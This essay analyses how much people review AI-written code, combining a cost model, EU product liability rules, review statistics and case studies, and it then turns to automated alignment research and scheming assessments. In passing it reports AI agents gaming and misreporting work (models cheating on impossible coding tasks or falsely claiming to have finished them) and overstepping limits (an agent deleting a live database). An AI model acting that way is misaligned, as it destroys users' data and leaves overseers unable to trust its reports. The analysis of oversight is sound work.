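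Suppose a defect would cost a company $1,000 and its customers another $9,000. With p at 5% and k and D at 1, the company has no reason to review the change, because its own loss is below the $2,000 threshold. If the customers' losses are counted too, the best review lasts 1.6 hours. It costs $161 and cuts the expected loss from $500 to $100, a net saving of $239. But the company would pay the whole $161 and get only $40 of the $400 reduction in expected loss, so it makes sense for the company to merge the change unread, even though this leaves the company and its customers worse off overall.

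Customers might raise the company's share of the loss by leaving or by demanding compensation in their contracts. Both work better for outages than for silent faults, because customers can't respond to a fault they don't notice, such as an overcharge of a few cents a month.

Liability law can move some of these losses back to the company. Under the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according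 to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The directive covers losses from death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its recitals treat data loss much as the formula does. If the victim can recover the data at no cost, for example from a backup, there is not automatically a loss to compensate.

Its limits matter at least as much for software companies. It compensates only individuals, not companies, and does not cover data that people use for work, even partly. Pure economic loss or a breach of privacy does not create liability under it alone, though other laws may cover them. Among the failures above, it would help a patient injured by a faulty pump, and perhaps someone who lost family photos to a bad update. It would not help Knight, an airline whose computers crashed or a company whose business database was wiped by an agent. The shop's overcharged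 customers would probably also have to rely on other law.

For the harms it does cover, the directive makes silent faults easier to prove, but only once someone suspects the software. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its effect, a court should presume that point once the claimant shows it is likely. According to the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to benefit from this. A court should also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as required.

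Under the directive, a manufacturer also stays responsible for a product after its sale, as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates. An update that substantially modifies a product counts as placing a new product on the market, so a pump sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if its maker substantially changes its software in 2027.

A court will judge the product by the safety the public is entitled to expect, so reading every line of a dangerous program does not seem to improve a company's legal position. The rules raise L for failures involving injuries or private data, but leave the company free to respond with closer reading, better tests or faster recalls.

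The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer on a public GitHub project can merge an agent's code unread at almost no risk to themselves. But a manufacturer that later builds the code into a product, such as a medical device, can be liable for defects in it.

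## Whether review rises with the stakes

If AI-written code is lightly reviewed because failures do little harm, a manufacturer who could end up in court over an agent's code should review it more than a volunteer who risks almost nothing by merging it unread. A proper test would compare changes that differ in only one respect. If low stakes explain the light review, people should review a change to payment code more often than a change to a page layout that is equally hard to check. If the difficulty of checking explains it, people should review a change more often once it becomes easier to check, even though a mistake in it would do no more harm.

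Both could happen at once. The best measure is whether anybody reviews a change at all, because reviews can get longer or shorter when checking gets easier.

### Which changes go unread

Public projects on GitHub offer the closest comparison. Agarwal and colleagues sampled some projects that merge changes without review. In those projects, the share of agent-written changes that nobody reviewed varied widely with the purpose of the change. It was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactorings (rewrites meant to preserve the program's behaviour) and 25% for bug fixes. For changes written by people, the share ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to the automated build and test setup.

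Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which agent-written changes to review by how risky they seem. A bad bug fix can reach users the same day, while a bad test never reaches them directly. If projects do choose this way, that supports the cheap-failure explanation.

But these types of change also differ in how easy they are to check. A bug fix usually comes with a report of what went wrong, so a reviewer can repeat the steps and see whether the fault has gone. For a refactoring, the reviewer has to establish that the program still behaves the same everywhere, which could take hours if the program is large. The difficulty explanation therefore also predicts that bug fixes get more review than refactorings. Its prediction for tests is unclear. Running a new test takes seconds, but a test that checks nothing also passes, and working out whether a test could ever fail takes some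 thought.

Timing could also explain part of the pattern. Agents' changes went without review much more often in mid-2025 than in early 2026, so a type of change that agents mostly wrote in the early months would have a lower overall review rate even if projects reviewed all types equally often in any given month. The published rates combine all the months.

Risk doesn't easily explain why review rates for human-written changes vary so little. A faulty test does little immediate harm whoever wrote it, yet these projects reviewed people's tests nearly as reliably as their other changes. Perhaps the projects apply one rule to all their human contributors. Or perhaps people read each other's changes partly to teach, learn and keep up with the project, which they can do with a test as well as with a bug fix.

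Even if projects do review riskier code more closely, they may underestimate the risk of changes to tests. Suppose a useless test later lets through a defect that costs $5,000 to fix. The escape loss of the test change is then $5,000, even though nothing breaks when it is merged. With k = 1, D = 1 and a 5% chance that the test is useless, a reviewer should spend about 55 minutes reading it. A project that skips this review because tests seem harmless also weakens the tests it relies on when it leaves other code unread.

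Reviewers' own answers look more like sorting by risk. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners how likely they would be to accept various changes without requesting more explanation, assuming that the automated checks had passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
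|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once (concurrency) | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Acceptance falls steeply from cleanup to security code, as the cheap-failure explanation predicts. But the dangerous changes on this list are also hard to check. Rahman and colleagues group the last three types together as both high-risk and demanding to reason about.

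Only 12% of respondents would accept an AI's change to speed up a program without more explanation, although a failed attempt usually just leaves the program slow, which is seldom a disaster. Respondents seem to want more explanation whenever automated checks don't settle the main question about a change, even if the stakes are modest. This again counts against the idea that people give up when checking is hard.

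The gap between human and AI authors is widest for refactorings. A broken refactoring does the same harm whoever wrote it, so the stakes cannot explain it. Respondents may think an AI is more likely to have broken something (a higher p in the model), or they may want an author who can vouch for the change. The survey probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation.

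However, what people say does not match what projects do. Respondents say they treat a colleague's cleanup very differently from a colleague's security change, but on GitHub the type of change made little difference to whether people's work was reviewed. These could both be true if reviewers look at everything and vary only how closely they look. The figures for AI refactorings are harder to reconcile. 20% of respondents would accept an AI refactoring without more explanation, but 41% of AI refactorings got no human review in the projects that merge unreviewed changes. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues likewise said that they require extra review for high-risk changes, which may also describe their intentions better than their habits.

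### Prototypes and production code

Developers describe reviewing code much more closely when other people will depend on it than when it is for a demonstration. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demo. Another reads and approves every line when doing serious work on part of a larger system. Some additions that agents make to existing programs get a stricter review than a colleague's would.

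This is better evidence than the GitHub figures, because here the stakes and the difficulty should have opposite effects on review. The developers said existing systems are harder to work on, since they contain a lot of old code and many connected parts. A prototype depends on very little else. Yet they reported reading more of the code in large systems than in prototypes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty decided how much people read.

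But the developer who reads every line gave a reason that isn't in the cost model. Colleagues rely on that developer to know exactly how the code works when they decide in meetings how to connect their systems. So the developer may do the extra reading only partly to find defects, and partly to gain knowledge that the team needs anyway.

The interviewees also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and nobody checked the answers against the developers' actual reviews.

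In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers, several of whom said they review production code more rigorously than internal or experimental code. The researchers then watched 14 of the engineers do a programming task with an AI agent. None mentioned security in their first request to the agent, even though they had just been discussing it, and only two noticed a security problem that the task description didn't mention.

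One of the two was working on a feature that lets users edit their profiles. She saw that the AI's code accepted whatever user number the request contained, so anyone could have edited another user's profile by sending a different number. An engineer who asks who should be allowed to make the edit can easily find this flaw. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain well why engineers miss flaws like it, but the low stakes of an exercise might. Another engineer said he was satisfied with his result but wouldn't have been in his actual job.

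Bappy and colleagues also report that the engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as boilerplate, the standard code that programmers reuse with little change. This is a problem for the cheap-failure explanation, which assumes that people know when to read closely. A form for editing a profile looks like a routine feature, so an engineer who sorts changes by how dangerous they look will only glance at it. Engineers who trained before AI tools existed did no better than those who have always used them, although 14 people are too few to settle that.

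Mistaking even a few dangerous changes for routine ones can be expensive. Suppose a team makes ten changes whose failure would each cost $1 million, recognises eight of them as dangerous and reviews those for the best length of time. With k = 1, D = 1 and p = 5%, the eight reviewed changes leave a total expected loss of $800, while the two that looked routine leave $100,000.

### After a costly failure

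After an expensive failure, a company has a better idea of what a mistake can cost, but its code is no easier to check than before. If the company then starts reviewing more, the stakes are probably the reason.

The best-known recent case is from Amazon Web Services, where engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes that interrupted one service for 13 hours in December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

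In March the newspaper reported on a series of incidents at Amazon's retail business, citing an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes as one factor. It said junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed this account as well, saying only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

If the newspaper is right, Amazon tightened review after failures had become expensive, which fits the cheap-failure explanation. But an outage may also make managers think that AI-assisted changes go wrong more often than they had assumed, and it puts pressure on them to do something visible. If Amazon is right, reading AI-written code more closely would not have prevented any of the incidents. A rule about approvals also doesn't guarantee closer reading, since senior engineers, like anyone else, can approve a change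 without comment.

Other companies responded partly by limiting the damage a failure could do. After its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, Replit said it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for the kind of update that had crashed its customers' computers, and hired two outside firms to review its code. Both staged releases and closer review make sense once a company knows its failures can do serious damage, so a company that limited the damage without reviewing more code would still fit the cheap-failure explanation.

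We know about these cases because the failures made the news. A fair test would also count companies that had a costly failure and did not change how they reviewed code.

### Where rules set the effort

DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for software in civil aircraft, sets how much checking a program needs instead of leaving that to the company. It assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet, such as showing that the source code matches its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking.

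| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number that need an independent check rises from 5 to 30. As the possible harm grows, the main change is in who does the checking. On GitHub, by contrast, most of the agent-written changes that got any review were reviewed only by the operator.

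The tests also become more thorough. At level C they have to run every statement in the program. At level B they also have to take every decision both ways, and at level A they have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The level depends only on the harm a failure could cause, so being hard to check does not lower it for a piece of software. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that the standards for cars (ISO 26262) and industrial equipment (IEC 61508) also grade software by how critical it is, and that all three require traceable evidence that it behaves correctly. They conclude that AI-written code accepted with minimal review cannot be certified under any of them.

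The most thorough checking can take far more work than writing the code. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a formal proof that its C code meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. At 1,800 hours a year and the cost model's $100 an hour, the proof comes to about $410 a line.

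Proving a 200-line change at the same rate would cost $82,000. With a 5% chance of a defect, the expense would be justified only if a missed defect would cost more than about $1.6 million. However, the proof found 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that cheaper testing had found.

None of this shows what companies would choose, because regulators require the effort in aviation and a publicly funded research centre in Australia did the work on seL4. The aviation rules may even suggest that companies would do less without them, as the model predicts when other people bear most of the loss.

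Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, describe a case in which developers did have some choice. AUMOVIO supplies electronics and software to car makers. Before its developers commit a change to safety-critical code, someone must review it, trace it to a written requirement and check it against coding standards. In a two-week pilot, nine of the developers used an AI assistant that could generate code, edit it or verify it against a set of rules. They could run the verification tool whenever they liked, and more of them named it as their most-used tool than named any other. They also ran it on code written by people.

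The code was as dangerous as it had been before the pilot, so this hints that people check more when checking gets easier, as the difficulty explanation predicts. The evidence is weak because verification got four votes and the other two tools got three each. The researchers, most of whom worked at Amazon Web Services, also did not record how often anyone ran the verification tool. The rapid spread of automated review at the customer-support firm also suggests that people check more when checking is easier.

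An easy check can also be a poor one. The rule checker found an average of 2.45 coding-rule violations per C function written by AUMOVIO's engineers, and 1.22 per function from the best AI model. The AI's code scored better because it tested for missing values in every function, which lowers the violation count, and not because it was safer. The engineers often left the test out because another part of the program already guaranteed the value. Redundant tests take up space and complicate timing, which can matter in a car. The developers don't seem to have been misled by the scores, since only one of the nine said the generated code always followed the rules.

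Tracing each change to a requirement probably helps a reviewer more. In one example from the AUMOVIO study, the requirement is that engine speed stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, and a reviewer can compare those numbers with the ones in the code. A reviewer who saw only the infusion pump's limit of 50 had nothing to compare it with.

High stakes can therefore make code easier to check, because somebody has already paid to write down what the code should do. This complicates any comparison between regulated software and a web shop, because they differ in both the stakes and how easy the code is to check.

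Wei and colleagues checked AI-written control software for three robots against such lists of requirements. They translated the code automatically into formal models and sent every failed proof back to the AI as a request for a correction. All 15 runs ended with code that passed every proof, while none of 30 single attempts without corrections did. Nobody had to read the formal models, but someone first had to write 23 to 81 requirements for each robot, and the finished programs were only about 220 to 620 lines long.

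### Stakes and difficulty together

Real cases exist for all four combinations of stakes and difficulty, and they don't all support the same explanation.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes do little harm** | Newcomers' small pull requests, merged within hours: cheap failures | Large prototypes that nobody reads: either explanation |
| **Mistakes do serious harm** | Stannard's command parser and the Bun port: neither, because automatic checks replace much of the reading | A healthcare platform whose operator can't review code: each explains a part |

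The newcomers' pull requests that Gao and colleagues studied are the clearest support for the cheap-failure explanation, provided that they really were easy jobs.

Prototypes can be hard to check. The developer who lets agents work freely on them also said that a change as small as a font size took a long time because the surrounding code was unfamiliar. Both explanations, hard checking and low-stakes failures, predict that such code goes unread, so these cases don't help decide between them.

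Stannard's project seems at first to be the strongest evidence against the cheap-failure explanation. His program splits a typed command into its parts, and an AI assistant called Netclaw uses the result to decide whether it may run the command without asking its user. If the program splits a command incorrectly, Netclaw could run something the user never approved. Thousands of installations depend on the program, yet Stannard rarely reads its code.

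He does check it, however. He collected thousands of commands that AI models had issued in real use, and whenever the program changes he runs them all through it in under a minute. Each failure that turns up later becomes another test case. The program also leaves overly complicated commands unanalysed, so Netclaw's user has to decide about those. A small chance of a defect remains, and Stannard thinks he would hardly ever find one by reading the code, because he doesn't know the full grammar of the two command languages.

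In the model's terms, testing has lowered p, and reading would have a low k and perhaps a low D, so skipping it can be rational even if L is high. This supports neither the best-case argument, since people still check, nor the cheap-failure explanation, since a wrongly approved command could delete somebody's files. Stannard is judging his own work, and he admits that no collection of commands could cover everything. Someone trying to trick Netclaw would presumably pick a command unlike any in the collection.

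Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is a larger example. In 2026 its developers used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. A translation is unusually easy to check because the old version shows what the new one should do with any input, and Bun already had a large set of tests. Checking it by reading the code is much slower. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 1,250 hours for every half million lines.

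Many developers depend on Bun, including users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which runs on it. Failures would therefore do a lot of damage, although the team could return to the Zig version if the new one went badly wrong. The amount of code makes reading it unattractive, which fits the explanation that checking is hard. Tests make up for much of the missing reading but may not make up for all of it, since the gap between results on visible and hidden tests in SpecBench grew with the size of the program.

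*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that AI agents wrote and a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling, payroll and backups. Nobody had a ready-made answer key for it. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software engineering, so reading the code was not a realistic option however long she spent, and D was close to zero for her as a reader.

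The stakes still affected what she did. She kept the agents away from live data, tested each change on a private copy of the system and approved it herself before release. Other agents reviewed the code without having seen the conversation that produced it. When an agent wrote a test, she had the original fault put back to see whether the test would catch it. Her checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items on four published lists of security concerns, though she had not consulted the lists when creating the checks.

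Some of the checks failed without anyone noticing at first. One audit stopped running. A report counted only the checks that returned a result in its pass rate, so if two out of ten never ran and the other eight passed, it would have shown 100%. One monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have tended to miss the same errors.

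She put great effort into checking because mistakes could be serious, as the cheap-failure explanation predicts. But how well the checks worked depended more on how hard each thing was to check than on the stakes. She could reliably judge a scheduling page by opening it, but looking at a backup didn't show whether it was usable, and several of the backup monitors confirmed only that an intermediate step had happened. The page therefore got the more reliable check, although a badly arranged page would only add a few clicks and a useless backup could lose the practice its records. Restoring a backup to a spare machine would have shown whether it worked, so the hard part was noticing that the monitors had never tested this.

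## What each explanation predicts where mistakes cannot be undone

A useless backup does no harm until somebody needs it, and by then the records are gone. Most software failures do little damage because somebody notices them quickly, but noticing a permanent loss quickly doesn't reverse it. The escape loss L therefore stays high however good the monitoring is, so people have good reason to check more carefully. The explanations for light review differ on how much the extra care will help.

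### More effort without more success

Suppose a change could cause a permanent loss of $1 billion. As in the cost model's examples, it has a 5% chance of a defect, and review costs $100 an hour. If the possible loss were only $1,000, none of the three teams below would review the change.

| | Cheap failures only (k = 1, D = 1) | Slow checking (k = 0.1, D = 1) | Low detection ceiling (k = 1, D = 0.8) |
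|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort spent** | 13 hours | 108 hours | 13 hours |
| **Delay** | Under two working days | Nearly three weeks for one reviewer | Under two working days, unless the team waits for a better method |
| **Remaining loss** | $100 | $1,000 | About $10 million |
| **Whether more money helps** | Yes, but little is left to gain | Yes, it buys hours and extra reviewers | Only if it buys a different way of checking |

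For a $1 million change, the remaining losses were $100, $1,000 and about $10,000. Raising the stakes a thousandfold did not change the first two teams' remaining losses, because they kept reading until little was left to find. Only the team with the low ceiling did worse, and its remaining losses were a thousand times larger.

The first column looks reassuring because it assumes that checking is fast and complete. The cheap-failure explanation doesn't assume this. It predicts only that people will read more when failures are expensive. Suppose a team's reviewers could never find more than a fifth of the defects (D = 0.2). This team would also skip the $1,000 change and start reading when the stakes rose, just as the cheap-failure explanation predicts. After 11.5 hours it would have found nearly everything it could find, but $40 million of the original $50 million expected loss would remain.

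Delay can itself do damage if a competitor is about to release something similar. If each hour of waiting costs $900 on top of the reviewer's $100, the slow team should stop after 85 hours instead of 108, which raises its remaining loss from $1,000 to $10,000. A company in a race can therefore check less than it otherwise would, even if no one has misjudged the danger.

### Flaws that buyers do not notice

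AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether people can hand over work that they cannot fully check. John Wentworth (2024) uses household goods as an example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claims that if he picked one of his own at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed that made his life clearly worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers who don't notice a flaw don't avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to spend money removing it.

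Wentworth expects the same to happen with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He is arguing against Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who he says expects people to delegate much of this effort to AI. Wentworth thinks the people delegating won't know what they want or what to look for, so they would get alignment research with hidden flaws. The goods in his house have hidden flaws too, but flaws in alignment research would matter far more. He thinks he and Christiano disagree because Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy.

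Rohin Shah, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as head of alignment and safety for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, replied that this misstates the belief he shares with Christiano, which is that checking work is easier than producing it. That can be true even when checking is hard. Shah says he doesn't care much about flaws he failed to notice in his refrigerator or keyboard, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

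Shah argues that someone who can't judge a refrigerator very well is still much better off buying one than making one. This resembles the cheap-failure explanation, but he isn't saying that the flaws are harmless. Other readers made the same point about water bottles, since anyone can see whether a bottle leaks. Wentworth answered with the examples of chairs and screens. People automatically bend their necks to see a badly placed screen, and the pain comes later, when its cause is no longer obvious.

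Both could be right about the chair. Suppose it will cause $200 worth of neck pain, a better design would have added $30 to the price, and finding this out takes four hours of research, or $400 worth of the buyer's time. The buyer would happily pay the extra $30 but would be foolish to do the research. One commenter on Wentworth's post similarly objects that someone who spends enough can find flaws in almost anything, and that buyers have far less to spend.

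Flawed chairs are therefore much like unread pull requests. They show that people don't find the flaws when little is at stake for each of them, but not whether people could find them if more were at stake. Wentworth has a better case if a million people buy the same chair. The pain then adds up to $200 million, enough to pay for a great deal of research, so if the flaw persists, either it is very hard to find or nobody who could find it would be paid to find it.

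The evidence from code mostly supports Shah's comparison. Running the hidden tests in SpecBench took far less work than building the programs, and the best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found most of the known bugs cheaply. But checking can take more work than writing for someone who needs to be nearly certain, as it did with the seL4 proof. Similarly, Wentworth says that stating exactly what he wants from a contractor in a formal language would take him at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind a proof about the code.

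Checking code can also be easier than writing it and still not be reliable enough. Human reviewers and the best AI reviewer together would have missed about 18% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. That may be acceptable for a web shop, but not where mistakes cannot be undone.

### Whether one unchecked property is enough

Another critic said Wentworth had shown that some properties are hard to verify but wrote as if most of the important ones were. Wentworth replied that if people's survival depends on a system having even one property they can't verify, they can't safely delegate the job of giving it that property. His candidates include whether the system strategically deceives people, whether it builds further AI systems, and whether, in unfamiliar situations, it understands a word like "human" or "dead" as people do.

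In software, too, a single unchecked property can spoil otherwise good work, as it did in the Claude-written compiler that accepted faulty programs.

Yet developers keep delegating with some success, because they learn from each failure which property they forgot. Stannard turns each failure of his command parser into a test case, so a mistake that was hard to foresee becomes easy to catch. This is a large part of why software seems easy to check. If the first failure does permanent damage, a test written afterward comes too late, so experience with code is a poor guide.

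Wentworth's claim is still a little too strong. If a property is only slow to verify, people can delegate the work and spend the time checking it, as the slow team in the table does. Delegation is a more serious problem when the detection ceiling is low, but how serious depends on how likely the property is to fail. Suppose a system needs 20 properties, and reviewers can check 19 of them perfectly but can't check the last one at all. If the last one fails one time in 20, better checking of the others won't reduce that risk. If it fails one time in a million, people might accept the risk. Wentworth's critic makes a related argument that some forms of deception are detectable, and that by studying those, developers could learn how often their training methods produce deceptive systems and change the methods if the rate is too high. That would help if the detectable forms are representative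 of the others.

### Research that decides whether an AI system is safe

Alignment research is the clearest example of AI work whose mistakes might be permanent. Under one leading proposal, AI agents would do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. This research would end in an overall safety assessment, which would estimate how likely the next model is to be free of scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such an assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

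They argue that researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. That judgement has no clear standard, and people often get it wrong. Agents that learn from human approval will repeat the mistakes people approve of.

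Bowkis and colleagues admit that human researchers make errors too, but give five reasons to expect the agents' errors to be harder to spot. The cost model helps to separate them, because they are not equally serious:

- Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, which more reviewers would partly fix.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that somebody is testing it. This slows checking until reviewers learn what to look for.
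- Training for human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they overlook, which lowers the detection ceiling.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that no person can follow, which lowers it further.
- Agents built on the same model share blind spots, so their results support each other less than they seem to.

The last problem can ruin an assessment even when every study in it is sound. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate that a model is scheming, then sees ten favourable studies, each with a result twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.02%. If they all depend on one assumption about how models work, they provide little more evidence than a single study, and the estimate is still about 11%.

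In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Physicists widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves. They gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and being wrong for decades had done little harm. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment has no equally safe way to learn from errors, because a company that trusts an overoptimistic assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

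They offer an argument and some examples, largely from coding and mathematics, but don't measure how often this would happen. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. They grant that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present, so the figures are better evidence that agents produce misleading work than that people can't detect it.

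Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because he thinks much alignment research is like ordinary science. Researchers run an experiment and interpret it, and a bad interpretation leads to predictions that the next experiment can contradict. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, so he expects them to do reasonably well when AI produces it.

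Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as identifying new dangers or developing overall strategies, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Philosophers and futurists work this way, and they seldom settle their questions. But he suspects that people can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances. Those systems could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. He also stresses that reviewers at this stage don't have to judge work far beyond human ability.

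Commercial pressure should help produce better methods for judging AI work, because the difficulty of judging it also slows companies that want AI to design drugs or train better models. But Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in those fields might matter less, so methods that are good enough there might not be good enough for alignment. The methods might also arrive too late.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that somebody eventually has to combine all the evidence into one estimate of the risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about that same step. The two accounts differ mainly on how much reliable evidence researchers will have by then.

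Science's good record doesn't settle this, since scientists built it largely where they could recover from their mistakes. Experiments on small models are similar, because if a result is wrong, somebody can repeat the experiment and little is lost. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for those experiments, but much less so for the decision to release a powerful model, where the people deciding may not get a second attempt.

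### A scoring bug that flatters a safety technique

Errors in the code that runs an experiment can make its results wrong. Bodkin and colleagues describe an invented case in which a five-person team uses a program to test different ways of training a model. The program gives each run a single score, based partly on safety, and automatically passes the best version of the model to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program. The automatic tests pass, and people have reviewed every pull request.

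An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that the program replaces any missing result with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run can therefore win on filled-in results, and the leader doesn't know whether one has.

Suppose a team used this program to compare four safety techniques and averaged two results for each:

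| Technique | Usefulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 72 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| D (crashed before the safety test) | 90 | 70 (filled in) | 80 |

Technique D wins. If its real safety result would have been 20, its score should have been 55, and it should have come last.

The bug, like the refund defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, is easy to find for anyone who asks the right question, but the reviewers who approved the code evidently hadn't asked it. Ordinary tests may well miss it too if they check only that the program produces a ranking.

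Researchers might never have a reason to look for the bug. They usually suspect a bug and investigate when a promising technique fails, but when it succeeds they are pleased and move on. They are therefore more likely to find bugs that make a technique look worse than bugs that make it look better, and the latter are likely to accumulate in a safety assessment. A bug can also make a good technique rank lower, and the team then forgets about it.

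If the same program were choosing layouts for the web shop, a bad choice would lower sales within days and somebody would switch back. Reverting a model is harder. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained model may be impossible to detect, and that removing it means retraining the model. Correcting one line of the scoring program won't undo any serious harm the model has caused by then.

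### Why higher stakes may not bring more care

The cheap-failure explanation is encouraging because it implies that people will check more carefully when they need to. But they will do so only if they realise that a change is dangerous, care enough about the loss, and abandon habits that have worked well for them.

A reviewer may not realise what is at stake. A line of code that fills in missing scores looks harmless, so a reviewer who sorts changes by how dangerous they seem would approve it with little checking, much as the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study treated a profile form as routine. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among the tasks with clear standards of success, but warn that such tasks contain many small judgements that affect larger conclusions. A shop that has lost a day's sales knows what its outages cost, but no AI company has learned from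 experience how much harm a false safety assessment can do at worst.

The reviewer may also bear too little of the loss. Suppose a mistake would cost the world $1 trillion, the company $1 billion and the reviewer a job worth $100,000. With a 5% chance of a defect and k and D both at 1, a reviewer who considered only the job would stop reading after 3.9 hours, leaving the world with an expected loss of $1 billion. A reviewer who considered only the company's loss would stop after 13.1 hours, reducing the world's expected loss to $100,000. Reading for 20 hours would reduce it to $100. Compared with stopping at 3.9 hours, the roughly 16 extra hours would cost $1,600 and remove nearly all of the $1 billion expected loss.

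Few people are that selfish, and AI researchers would have to live through an AI catastrophe like everyone else. But a delayed release causes the reviewer some trouble this week, while the catastrophe is unlikely and would mostly hurt strangers.

Habits and tools from low-stakes work may carry over as well. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the public repositories of 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than the author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. These are the rates for June 2026:

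| Type of change | Every change counts equally | Repositories weighted by regular contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| No traces of AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| From very prolific accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

(The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. The other rows leave them out.)

Without weighting, people review AI-written changes less often than human-written ones. The gap disappears when repositories with more regular contributors get more weight. So the lower rate probably comes from repositories where a few people merge many AI-written changes, and the typical contributor works on a project that reviews both kinds equally often. The prolific accounts get much less review with or without the weighting, but Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume and didn't check whether AI had written their changes.

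Reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines of reviewed code in early 2024. By June 2026, the figure had fallen to 1.4 for changes with traces of AI use and 1.8 for the rest. The decline for the rest may partly reflect AI use that left no trace, since Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when a tool had labelled its work. Excluding the prolific accounts, the published figures imply that reviewers wrote roughly twice as many comments in total in June 2026 as in January 2024, spread over five times as many lines.

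These projects seem to get more independent review than the wider GitHub sample, where someone besides the author took part in reviewing only 48% of human-written changes. Either higher stakes or larger teams could explain the difference, and tiny projects counted as much as large ones in that sample. The most consequential code at AI companies is private, and neither study covers it.

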